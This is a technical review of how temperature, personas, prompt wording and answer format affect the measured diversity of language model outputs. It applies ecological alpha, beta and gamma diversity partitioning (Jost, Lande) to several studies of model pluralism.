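Experiments on real models seem to give conflicting results about how much temperature matters. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) counts effective categories directly. The researchers asked six models to answer as a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean, and to rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of twelve emotions, such as pride or guilt, in everyday situations. They ran each prompt 190 times. As the American persona, the models used an average of 2.79 effective ratings, while real Americans used 4.94. The researchers then raised each model's temperature from its default to the highest setting that still gave coherent answers.

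The table sets their result beside three others.

| Study | Temperature | Score | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| *More Is Not More* | 0.7 to 1.0 | Average distance between opinions | Rise of 0.001 to 0.004 |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Default to 1.0 or 1.5 | Effective number of ratings | Change under 0.5 in 13 of 15 cases |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.3 to 1.0 | Coverage of human answers | Large rise, but more answers outside the human range |
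| Lee and Wang | Default to 0.4 above it | Error in correlations between questionnaires | Rise of 0.07 to 0.11 |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different ranges of temperature. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared settings from 0.2 to 2.0 for one small model, Mistral 7B, on 48 prompts per persona. With the Chilean persona, 41 of the 48 prompts showed no significant difference between 0.7 and 1.0, but 23 showed a shift between 0.2 and 2.0 that exceeded the researchers' threshold for a negligible effect. They describe the practical effect of temperature as minimal, which fits the middle of the range better than its ends. A study that starts at 0.3, as Yang and colleagues' did, is more likely to find an effect than one that starts at 0.7.

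The result also depends on which score is used. A human answer counts as covered if at least one model answer is near it, so a few unusual answers can raise coverage a lot while barely changing the average distance. In Majer and colleagues' book reviews, coverage also rose for all five models when the temperature increased from 0.7 to 1.5.

The tasks differ too. *More Is Not More* tested temperature on five models, and a typical answer contained about 17 separate opinions. A single answer to an open-ended question may therefore contain most of what the model tends to bring up, and a slightly higher temperature mostly rewords it. In one example about masculinity, the answer at a temperature of 0.7 described boys learning to be a protector, a provider and "in charge". At 1.0, "in charge" became "leader".

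The average distance may miss some effects of temperature. At the higher temperature, the number of opinion clusters rose significantly in four of the five models and fell significantly in the fifth, Llama. But these comparisons appear to use raw counts, so the temperature may only have changed how many opinions the models listed.

The changes in emotion ratings were small partly because some were probably noise. The GPT model accepted only its default temperature, so its second run was a repeat of the first. Even so, its effective number for the Chilean persona rose by 0.135, a statistically significant change. DeepSeek's effective number for the same persona rose no more than this, by 0.13, at a higher temperature.

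The big exception was Qwen with the American persona, which rose by 3.4 effective ratings from fewer than two at its default setting. Qwen's more varied answers didn't match people's any better. Across all three personas, its score for matching nine patterns in the human data fell from 4 to 1, on a scale from −9 to 9.

Lee and Wang measured whether simulated people's answers to two questionnaires are related in the same way as real people's answers. The error rose with temperature in all three models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 0.254 at the default temperature to 0.363 when the temperature was 0.4 higher. Random variation in each answer probably obscured the relationship between the two questionnaires.

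A higher temperature also did not stop the models from using only a few of the response options when they had no persona. This is probably because, under the temperature formula, an option with a near-zero probability stays rare at any moderate temperature.

Very high temperatures cause a different problem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to discard over 70% of the open models' answers at a temperature of 1.5 because they didn't follow the required format. Diversity calculated from the remaining answers reflects an unrepresentative part of the output.

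The default temperature is the sensible choice for describing what users see, since most people never change it. A researcher who wants to find out what a model can express at all could try several temperatures and report how many answers don't make sense at each one.

### What a persona adds

The prompt can change the number much more than the temperature does. *More Is Not More* varied two features of the prompt separately, how much it tells the model about the person it should speak as, and how the conversation runs. The study used 100 open-ended questions that real users had typed to chatbots, such as what is wrong with capitalism, and seven models from seven companies. There were five levels of persona:

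- **None:** the model is only told that it is a helpful assistant.
- **Role:** one sentence gives an occupation, such as elementary school teacher.
- **Basic:** the prompt adds a name, age, race, gender and location.
- **Mid:** the prompt adds education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning.
- **Pro:** the prompt adds a life story of about 150 words.

The four levels with a persona describe the same 20 people. In the simplest format, each persona answers each question once. In the interview format, it also gets the follow-up "What else do you think about this topic?" twice. In the discussion format, five personas talk for three rounds and can read what the others have written.

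A language model then split the answers into separate opinions. Of the 398 opinions checked by hand, 98.2% were correct. The table averages the seven models' published figures for single answers. The cluster counts and Vendi Scores come from samples cut to the same size.

| Persona | Average distance | Clusters | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 75.7 | 22.5 |
| Role | 0.659 | 105.3 | 30.5 |
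| Basic | 0.652 | 99.4 | 29.1 |
| Mid | 0.655 | 102.1 | 29.8 |
| Pro | 0.672 | 104.9 | 31.7 |

The one-sentence occupation accounts for about 82% of the total rise in average distance and all of the rise in the number of clusters. The models gave fewer opinions when they had a persona, about 204 per question with the full life story compared with 338 without a persona, so the extra variety doesn't come from longer lists.

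Adding a name and demographic details lowered the average distance significantly in three of the seven models and raised it in two. The study suggests that the details may push a model toward stereotypes. A simpler possible explanation is that, in the published examples, the occupation prompt ends with an instruction to respond from that perspective, and the longer prompts don't. In 84 judgments of matched answers, human raters found the occupation answer broader 38% of the time and the demographic answer broader 29% of the time, which isn't a significant difference.

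The number is higher when prompts assign an occupation than when they assign no persona. But the 20 answers with occupations come from 20 different prompts, while those without a persona all come from one repeated prompt. The higher number describes variety across the whole set of prompts, which a user who talks to one persona won't see.

Some of the added distance may also come from topics and examples rather than values. When asked why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, a model without a persona wrote that people often misread assertiveness as aggression. With a full persona, it wrote that classmates call confident girls bossy and confident boys leaders. The second answer adds a classroom and a comparison with boys, but both answers are objections to treating assertive women unfairly. The change of scene increases the distance between their embeddings whether or not the value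 has changed.

Simple instructions increased diversity much less than personas did. Asking the model to consider diverse perspectives raised the average distance by 0.001 to 0.015, depending on the model. Giving it one of five personalities, such as analytical and cautious, had about 37% of the effect of giving it an occupation.

The format of the conversation changed the average distance almost as much as a persona did. For the six models tested in every format, the average distance without a persona was 0.603 for single answers, 0.655 for interviews and 0.642 for group discussions. Interviewing a model, which meant asking it twice what else it thought, therefore added 0.05, while giving it an occupation as a persona added 0.06.

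The effect of a persona also depends on the format. The full life story raised the number of clusters by 46% in single answers and 82% in interviews, but by only 15% in discussions. Reading one another's contributions may have drawn the personas toward the same points. Telling them to agree lowered the average distance, but telling them to disagree didn't raise it.

### Six ways to ask for a metaphor

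*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* shows how differently two scores can react to the same change of prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 models a baseline prompt, "Write a metaphor about" the topic, and five rewordings of it for each of twelve topics. One rewording simply asked for a creative metaphor, and another asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

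One of their scores was effective rank, which treats the answers' embeddings as a cloud of points and counts the directions in which the cloud spreads. The calculation first subtracts the average embedding from each answer's embedding. It then finds the share of the variance along each independent direction and converts the entropy of these shares to an effective number, as the Vendi Score does with its eigenvalues. If two directions each have half the variance, the effective rank is 2, but if one has 90% and the other 10%, it is 1.38.

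Effective rank does not measure how far apart the answers are. If every answer moved twice as far from the average, each direction's share of the variance would stay the same, and so would the effective rank. So a topic can rank low on average distance and high on effective rank, as metaphors for time did. Within a model, they were the least diverse of the twelve topics by average distance, because most answers compared time to a river, but the second most diverse by effective rank, because the small differences among those river metaphors pointed in many directions.

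With the poet prompt, the effective rank of all 15 models' combined answers rose 175%, from 43.7 to 120.2. Their average dissimilarity rose 30%, from 0.341 to 0.443. The poet prompt produced answers about a quarter shorter than the baseline, so longer answers can't explain the increase.

To check whether the models had more ideas or only more varied language, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the main idea of each answer in samples of 100 per topic, for the baseline and two of the rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

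The count cannot show whether rewording changes only the language, because it includes only ideas that occur in at least 10 of the 100 answers. The share of answers that fitted no such idea rose from 20% at baseline to between 39% and 45% with the rewordings. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that these leftover answers could be many small new ideas or just one-off variations.

If every leftover answer expressed a different idea, the published averages would give an effective number of about 8 for the baseline and between 19 and 24 for the rewordings. These are rough upper limits, so the true effect of rewording could be anything from almost no new ideas to more than twice as many ideas as the baseline. Grouping the leftover answers by hand would narrow this range and take little work compared with collecting the original 54,000 answers.

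### Forced choices and open answers

The prompt also determines what kind of answer a model can give. Early studies of models' opinions mostly used multiple-choice questionnaires. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) questioned this practice by examining the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that asks people how far they agree with a list of political statements. Most earlier studies using the quiz forced models to pick one of its options. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantially different answers when they were free not to choose. The answers also changed with the exact instruction used to force a choice, when the statements were paraphrased, and when models could reply in open text.

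Forcing a model to choose can raise or lower its diversity score. Suppose a model lays out two sides of a dispute in every open answer. When forced to pick one, it might choose each side half the time, for an effective number of 2. But even with the same open answers, a slight preference for one side could lead it to pick that side nearly every time, for an effective number close to 1.

Different closed formats can also give different results. In the ratings that Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected, three of the six models made the American persona more expressive overall than the Latin American ones, two did the opposite, and one showed no clear difference. All six changed their answer when the researchers asked them directly which of two people would express an emotion more strongly. The three that had rated the American more expressive and the one that had shown no clear difference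 chose the Latin American in 54% to 86% of cases. The other two, Mistral and Qwen, switched to the American, choosing the Latin American in only 14% and 2% of cases.

The format may not be the only cause, because the language changed too. The original Latin American prompts were in Spanish, while all the direct comparisons were in English. When the researchers repeated the ratings in English, Gemini and DeepSeek reversed their answers. Mistral, Qwen and Phi did not, so for those three the format is the more likely explanation.

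Some results held in both formats, which makes them much better evidence about what a model tends to express. In the human data, Americans expressed emotions that assert independence, such as pride and anger, more strongly than emotions that connect people, such as friendliness. All six models reversed this pattern in their ratings, and five still reversed it when they had to choose between two emotions.

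Abels and colleagues tried 14 versions of the instruction to answer as a person from a given country, and found that the wording had only a modest effect on how well the models predicted people's responses. One version told the model to prefer moderate responses when uncertain, while another told it not to stay near the middle of every scale. Instructions like these could still change the spread of the answers even if the average stays accurate, so a study of diversity would have to test for that separately.

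### A range of values or an unstable answer?

A model's answers may vary because it expresses a range of values, as when it gives each side of a genuine dispute, or because of details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. Suppose a researcher asks the streets question in two wordings with the same meaning. With the first wording, 90% of the answers favor expansion, and with the second, 10% do. Together the answers split 50/50, which gives an effective number of 2, the same as for a model whose answers split 50/50 under both wordings.

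These two models would serve users very differently. With the first, most people who use the same wording get the same view, and the wording determines which one. If supporters and opponents of car-free streets also tend to phrase the question differently, each group may mostly get its own opinion back, even though the pooled diversity number would still be high.

A researcher can test whether the form of a question affects a model's answer by writing several versions of each question. Some would be paraphrases, some would list the options in another order, and some would reverse the statement, so that a consistent model would agree with one version and disagree with the other. A model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite is probably responding to the form of the question.

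The next step is to compare the shares of each position between versions, using the total variation distance, which is 0.8 in the example. Sampling alone produces some distance, but two samples of a hundred answers from the same even split would typically differ by only about 0.06. If the distance between versions is well above what sampling produces, part of the measured diversity comes from the wording.

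A model that picks at random also gives stable shares under every wording, so we also need to test whether a model's answers fit together. If a model supports car-free streets for the sake of clean air, we would expect it to favor a diesel tax more often later in the same conversation. If it picked at random, its first answer wouldn't help us predict the second. Smolin and Wilder similarly checked whether a quantity inferred from some of a model's outputs could predict others.

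Lee and Wang provide some evidence of this kind. They gave models personas built from real people's answers to one questionnaire and had the models answer a second. For 139 pairs of questionnaires, they compared the correlations between the two sets of answers with the same correlations among real people. The simulated and human correlations agreed fairly well, at 0.70 to 0.73 in all three models, and 83% to 87% of the simulated correlations had the same sign as the human ones. The variety that personas add therefore has some of the structure of human variety, though raising the temperature weakened that structure.

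The same study also found signs of instability. Among real people, the correlation between two questionnaires is the same whichever comes first. In the simulations, it often depended on which questionnaire supplied the persona and which one the model completed. The two results differed by about 0.25 on average. Much of that could be chance, because each correlation came from only 40 simulated people, and sampling noise alone would produce an average difference of roughly 0.18. But chance is unlikely to explain the largest gap. The correlation was 0.63 when Qwen received people's answers about empathy and completed a test of conscientiousness, and −0.41 when the questionnaires were swapped.

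Both tests require researchers to decide first which changes to a prompt should not affect the answer. The order of the options clearly should not affect it, while a persona is supposed to. The prompt's language is a harder case. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that, on balance, all six models came closer to the human patterns when the prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas were in English instead of Spanish. This could count as instability because the question is the same in both languages, though some change in the values a model expresses might be appropriate because a language also carries cultural associations. Researchers should decide how to treat such cases before they collect the answers, or they may be tempted to call the variation they like pluralism and the rest noise.

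## Diversity within and between prompts, personas and models

A model might support car-free streets in 90% of its answers to one wording of a question and 10% of its answers to another. When the answers are pooled, their effective number is 2, the same as for a model that splits evenly under both wordings. Within each wording, the first model's order-1 effective number is 1.38.

The gap between the diversity of a model's pooled answers and the diversity of its answers to a single wording can grow with the number of wordings. Suppose a researcher words a question in ten ways. One model expresses the same value every time it sees a given wording, but a different value for each wording. Another expresses all ten values equally often under every wording. Each model's pooled answers contain 10 effective values, but within a single wording the first model expresses 1 and the second expresses 10.

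The ecologist Robert Whittaker named the quantities in this comparison. Alpha diversity is the diversity within a typical site, gamma diversity is the diversity of all the sites pooled, and beta diversity measures how much the sites differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* illustrates them with two forests that have the same 50 species. Every plot in the first forest contains all 50, while each plot in the second contains only one, which varies from plot to plot. The forests have the same gamma diversity, but the first has high alpha and low beta diversity, and the second has low alpha and high beta diversity.

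For language models, the "sites" can be prompts, personas or whole models, and we can call the three quantities within-source, pooled and between-source diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that pooled diversity could be low because each model repeats itself, or because the models, though individually varied, all produce similar ideas. Making each model more varied would address the first problem, and adding models with different ideas would address the second.

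### What a single user sees

A user who keeps asking the model with fixed answers a question in the same words will always see the same value. Only users who happen to word the question differently will see the other nine. With the other model, a user can find more values by asking again, but any one answer may still contain only one.

Treating each answer as a source too splits pooled diversity into three parts: the diversity within an answer, the differences between answers to the same wording, and the differences between wordings. At order 1, with suitable averaging, pooled diversity is the product of these three numbers. Three models can therefore all have a pooled diversity of 10 but get it from different combinations of the three parts.

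| Model | Inside an answer | Between answers | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all ten values every time | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives one value at random | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gives one value fixed by the wording | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The model that lists all ten values comes closest to the Overton aim, because each reader sees the whole range. If a population is split evenly over the ten values, the model that picks one at random meets the distributional aim. The model with fixed answers meets neither aim, because its answers to any one wording have a total variation distance of 0.9 from the population's, even though its pooled answers match the population's if people use all ten wordings equally often.

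The between-source number should be close to 1 when the sources are paraphrases of one question. If the model is steerable, the number should be higher when the sources are personas with different values.

### Subtracting or dividing

To calculate the between-source number, a researcher first needs an average for the sources. For Shannon entropy, this is the mean of the sources' entropies, weighted by each source's share of the statements:

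H_within = Σ w H

The pooled entropy is never lower than this average. The difference, H_between, measures how much knowing the source reduces uncertainty about the value. Information theorists call it mutual information, and Leinster uses it to describe ecological communities made up of smaller ones. For the model whose ten wordings each yield one value, H_within is 0 and H_between is ln 10, because the wording determines the value.

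In the 1990s, the ecologist Russell Lande promoted this additive split, in which beta is gamma minus alpha, for several diversity indices. It keeps all three quantities in the same units and works for any index whose pooled value can't fall below the average across groups, including the Gini-Simpson index.

As Jost showed in 2006, converting the entropies to effective numbers turns the sum into a product, since e^(a + b) equals e^a × e^b:

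pooled number = within number × between number

The between number is 1 when all the sources have the same shares, and N when N equally weighted sources have nothing in common. It can therefore be read as an effective number of distinct sources.

In *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, Jost (2007) extended the multiplicative split to other orders. Jost prefers it because a measure of how much sources differ shouldn't depend on how diverse each source is. For example, the measured difference between two equal-sized sources that share no values should be the same whether each expresses 3 equally common values or 10.

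| Calculation | 3 values each | 10 values each |
|---|---|---|
| Gini-Simpson index, pooled minus within | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Effective number, pooled minus within | 3 | 10 |
| Shannon entropy, pooled minus within | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Effective number, pooled divided by within | 2 | 2 |

The sources are completely different in both cases, but as they become more diverse, the Gini-Simpson difference shrinks and the difference between effective numbers grows. Only the entropy difference and the ratio of effective numbers stay the same, and they are equivalent because e^0.69 ≈ 2. Lande's additive split is therefore safe to use with Shannon entropy, but subtracting effective numbers or raw Gini-Simpson indices does not reliably measure how different the sources are.

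Subtraction can rank pairs of sources in the wrong order. Suppose two sources each express 10 equally common values and share six of them. Their pooled order-1 number is 13.2, so subtraction gives 3.2, which is more than the 3 it gives for the two small sources that have no values in common. Division gives 1.32 for the overlapping pair and 2 for the distinct pair.

The ratio also works at other orders. If a researcher pools N equal-sized sources with nothing in common, every share is divided by N, so the pooled Σp^q is N^(1−q) times the average Σp^q of the sources. Raising the pooled sum and the average to the power 1/(1−q) gives the pooled and within effective numbers, and the pooled number is exactly N times the within number. This holds even when some sources are much more diverse than others.

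Jost tested the idea on 11,696 butterflies from a South American rainforest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer (canopy or understory) as in the other. With the raw Gini-Simpson index, the average layer appeared to contain 95% of the forest's diversity, which most ecologists would take to mean that the layers were nearly identical. After conversion, the figure was 59%, close to the minimum of 50% for two layers with no species in common. The between number is therefore about 1.7 out of a possible 2.

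Subtraction is still useful to someone who has consulted one source and wants to know how many more effective values a second would add. The difference between 3 and 10 matters to that person. The number added depends on how diverse the sources are as well as how much they differ from each other.

### Average first, convert afterward

The result also depends on whether researchers average before or after converting entropies to effective numbers. Critics of Hill numbers objected that the average within-source effective number could exceed the pooled one, which makes no sense if the first is meant to be part of the second. Jost replied that this happens only when researchers average the effective numbers, instead of averaging the entropies and then converting that average.

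Suppose one wording always draws the same value and another draws 20 other values equally often. With equal numbers of statements from each, the pool has 8.9 effective values at order 1. The average of 1 and 20 is 10.5, so subtracting it from the pooled number gives −1.6, even though the two wordings share no values. The average entropy of the two wordings is half of ln 20, which converts to 4.5 effective values. Dividing 8.9 by 4.5 gives 2, as it should for two wordings with no overlap.

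### Sources of unequal size

If a researcher collects 900 statements with one wording and 100 with another, the between number can't reach 2. Its maximum at order 1 is the effective number of the weights, which is 1.38 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A result of 1.38 would therefore mean that the two sets of statements express no values in common, but someone who compared it with 2 would wrongly conclude that they overlap a great deal.

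At order 2, unequal weights cause a worse problem, because researchers disagree about how to average the Gini-Simpson index. Biologists have traditionally weighted each source by its size. Suppose one source with 80% of the statements expresses ten values equally often, and a second source with the other 20% always expresses an eleventh. The traditional average gives a between number of 2.7 distinct sources, although there are only two.

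Physicists instead weight each source by the square of its size, which gives a sensible 1.47 in this example, but their method can fail when sources overlap. If the larger source splits 60/40 between two values and the smaller one always gives the more common value, the within number is 1.82 and the pooled number is 1.77, so the between number falls below 1. In 2006, Jost advised ecologists not to use the Gini-Simpson index to split diversity into within and between parts when weights are unequal. At order 1, the split works with any weights.

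The simplest remedy is to collect the same number of statements from every source. This gives each wording equal weight, which suits a test of whether wording affects the model. Equal weights don't describe users, though, if nine in ten of them phrase the question the same way. To describe users, a researcher can weight each wording by how often people use it, use order 1, and report the maximum along with the result.

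### Two conversation formats

*More Is Not More* measures how much two conditions differ by taking the Vendi Score of their pooled opinions and subtracting the average of their separate scores, weighted by the number of opinions in each. It cites Jost's 2007 paper for this additive split, although Jost argued there for a multiplicative one. Because the measure averages effective numbers directly, it could in principle be negative even for two conditions with nothing in common.

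The effect of subtraction is visible in the study's comparison of personas with basic demographic details and personas with a full life story. The "average" column below is the mean of the two conditions' own Vendi Scores. The ratio is the sum of this average and the published difference, divided by the average. Weighting the two conditions differently would change each ratio by no more than 0.03.

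| Model | Average | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 44.4 | 11.9 | 1.27 |
| Kimi | 36.0 | 10.6 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek | 36.7 | 10.3 | 1.28 |
| Qwen | 41.5 | 9.9 | 1.24 |
| Grok | 37.0 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| Llama | 22.6 | 5.2 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.2 | 3.9 | 1.17 |

The extra detail appears to change Grok's opinions much more than Llama's when the change is measured by subtraction, but the two models are practically equal when it is measured by division. Their scores differ mostly because Grok's opinions are more diverse under both kinds of persona.

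Part of every score is sampling noise. In the study, two random halves of the data from a single setup, DeepSeek without a persona, had a between-condition score of 4.0. Comparing the default temperature with a higher one gave 3.3, below this baseline, which fits the study's conclusion that temperature adds little diversity.

The study then uses the baseline of about 4 for every model and condition, which is too low for most of them if noise grows in proportion to diversity. The two halves had a Vendi Score of 26.1 together and about 22.1 each on average, a ratio of 1.18. At that ratio, noise alone would account for about 6.6 of the 10.3 difference in the table between DeepSeek's two kinds of persona. Splitting every condition in half would show whether noise grows this way, and would require no new answers.

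The study's main result about formats uses a different measure, the share of opinion clusters in one condition that have no close match in the other. The study compared interviews with group discussions, using the same five personas with full life stories. On average, 79% of the clusters in one format had no close match in the other, compared with 29% for the random halves. The study subtracts the second figure from the first and concludes that roughly half of each format's clusters are genuinely absent from the other.

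Jost's objection doesn't apply to this result, because it doesn't involve subtracting effective numbers, but the result does depend on the baseline. If sampling misses 29% of the clusters that the formats share, the truly absent share would be about 70% rather than half, because sampling can only miss a match that exists. But the baseline comes from a condition without personas, and answers from detailed personas probably contain more one-off opinions, which would raise the share of unmatched clusters even between two runs of the same format.

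Another of the study's checks partly supports this worry. It divided 20 personas, each with a full life story and giving single answers, into random groups of five. Across the six models tested, an average of 73% of one group's clusters had no match in another group, compared with 82% when the five personas stayed the same and the format changed. The format may matter even more than who is speaking, or any small set of persona answers may miss most of what another set contains. Interviewing the same five personas twice and comparing the two runs would help distinguish these explanations.

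The study recommends combining formats, which probably produces more opinions than using one alone. Without repeated runs, though, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from changing the format and how much from collecting more answers.

The study found that adding personas contributes about as much coverage as adding detail, but this finding relies on subtraction. The difference between groups of five personas was similar to the difference between 20 basic personas and 20 detailed ones. Five personas should express fewer effective opinions than 20, so a similar difference is a larger proportion of what the smaller groups express. Dividing instead of subtracting would therefore probably strengthen the study's advice to add personas instead of details, although ratios from smaller groups are noisier.

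The findings about persona detail within each format don't depend on subtraction, because they involve no split at all.

### Do models reuse the same values?

The moral dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected from Reddit can also be split this way, with each dilemma as a source. At order 1, the average dilemma drew 6.6 effective values from models and 10.3 from people. For all the dilemmas pooled, the number was between 12.5 and 18.4 for models and between 39.2 and 53.4 for people. Dividing gives the between-dilemma numbers:

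- Models: 1.9 to 2.8
- People: 3.8 to 5.2

The values in the models' reasons vary across dilemmas about as much as they would if the dilemmas fell into two or three equally common groups that shared no values. For people, the equivalent is four or five groups. This suggests that models apply the same values to different dilemmas more often than people do.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, including that each entropy was divided by ln 60. With the alternative within-dilemma numbers of about 3.5 for models and 8.2 for people, the between-dilemma ranges would be 3.6 to 5.3 for models and 4.8 to 6.5 for people. Because these ranges overlap, the contrast would be much less certain.

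It also mixes two kinds of weights, since the pooled shares count every mention of a value equally while the averages count every dilemma equally. Small samples probably also make the between-dilemma numbers too high, especially for people, because they lower the within-dilemma numbers. If the models' numbers stayed the same, the average for people would have to rise from 10.3 to about 14 for the ranges to meet, but the earlier correction, based on plausible assumptions, raised it only to about 12.

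Different dilemmas also attracted different commenters, so some of the variation between dilemmas may be variation between groups of people. Reusing values isn't necessarily a defect, since a person who applies the same principles to a wedding and a work shift may just be consistent. Someone would have to read the reasons, not just the figures, to distinguish consistency from a habit of mentioning autonomy whatever the problem is.

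### When indices disagree about the same models

The choice of index can also change the conclusion about whether models have become less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues split the diversity of their 15 models' metaphors in this way, treating each model as a source. They used both Rao's index (the average dissimilarity of two random answers) and effective rank (the number of directions in which the embeddings spread).

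When every model contributes the same number of answers, Rao's index splits exactly into diversity within models plus diversity between them, because with cosine dissimilarity it equals the total variance of the embeddings. With the baseline prompt, the index was 0.341 for the pooled answers and averaged 0.191 within models. The remaining 0.150, or 44% of the total, came from differences between the models' average embeddings.

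Jost's conversion gives a less striking result. The two values become effective numbers of 1.24 and 1.52, and their ratio means that the 15 models count as only 1.23 distinct ones. But the similarity floor keeps this number low. Even if each model repeated a single idea of its own, and any two of these ideas had a similarity of 0.7, the models would count as only 1.39 distinct ones.

All five rewordings of the prompt raised both indices within models and in the pool. Between models, effective rank rose by 7% to 26%, with the largest increase, from 6.5 to 8.1, for the prompt that cast the model as a poet. Rao's index between models rose by 4% for one rewording but fell by 3% to 12% for the other four. With the poet prompt, it was higher than at baseline for only one of the twelve topics.

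To compare models, Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each model's embeddings and rescaled the averages to the same length. Each model is then a point on a sphere. Rao's index depends only on how close the points are to their mean direction, while effective rank depends on how they are arranged around it.

We can picture four models as pins in a globe, all at the same distance from the North Pole. In one arrangement, two pins share a point on one side of the pole and the other two share a point on the opposite side. In another, the four pins are evenly spaced around the pole. Rao's index is the same for both arrangements because the pins are equally far from the pole. But the effective rank is 1 for the first, which spreads along one line, and 2 for the second, which spreads equally along two.

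The rewordings had a similar effect. The models' average answers stayed about as close together, or moved slightly closer, but differed in more directions. Rao's index is the more relevant index for someone deciding whether to consult a second model, because it measures how different the typical answers are. By that index, the rewordings did little to separate the models, and most of the added variety was within each model, so a person who uses only one can find it.
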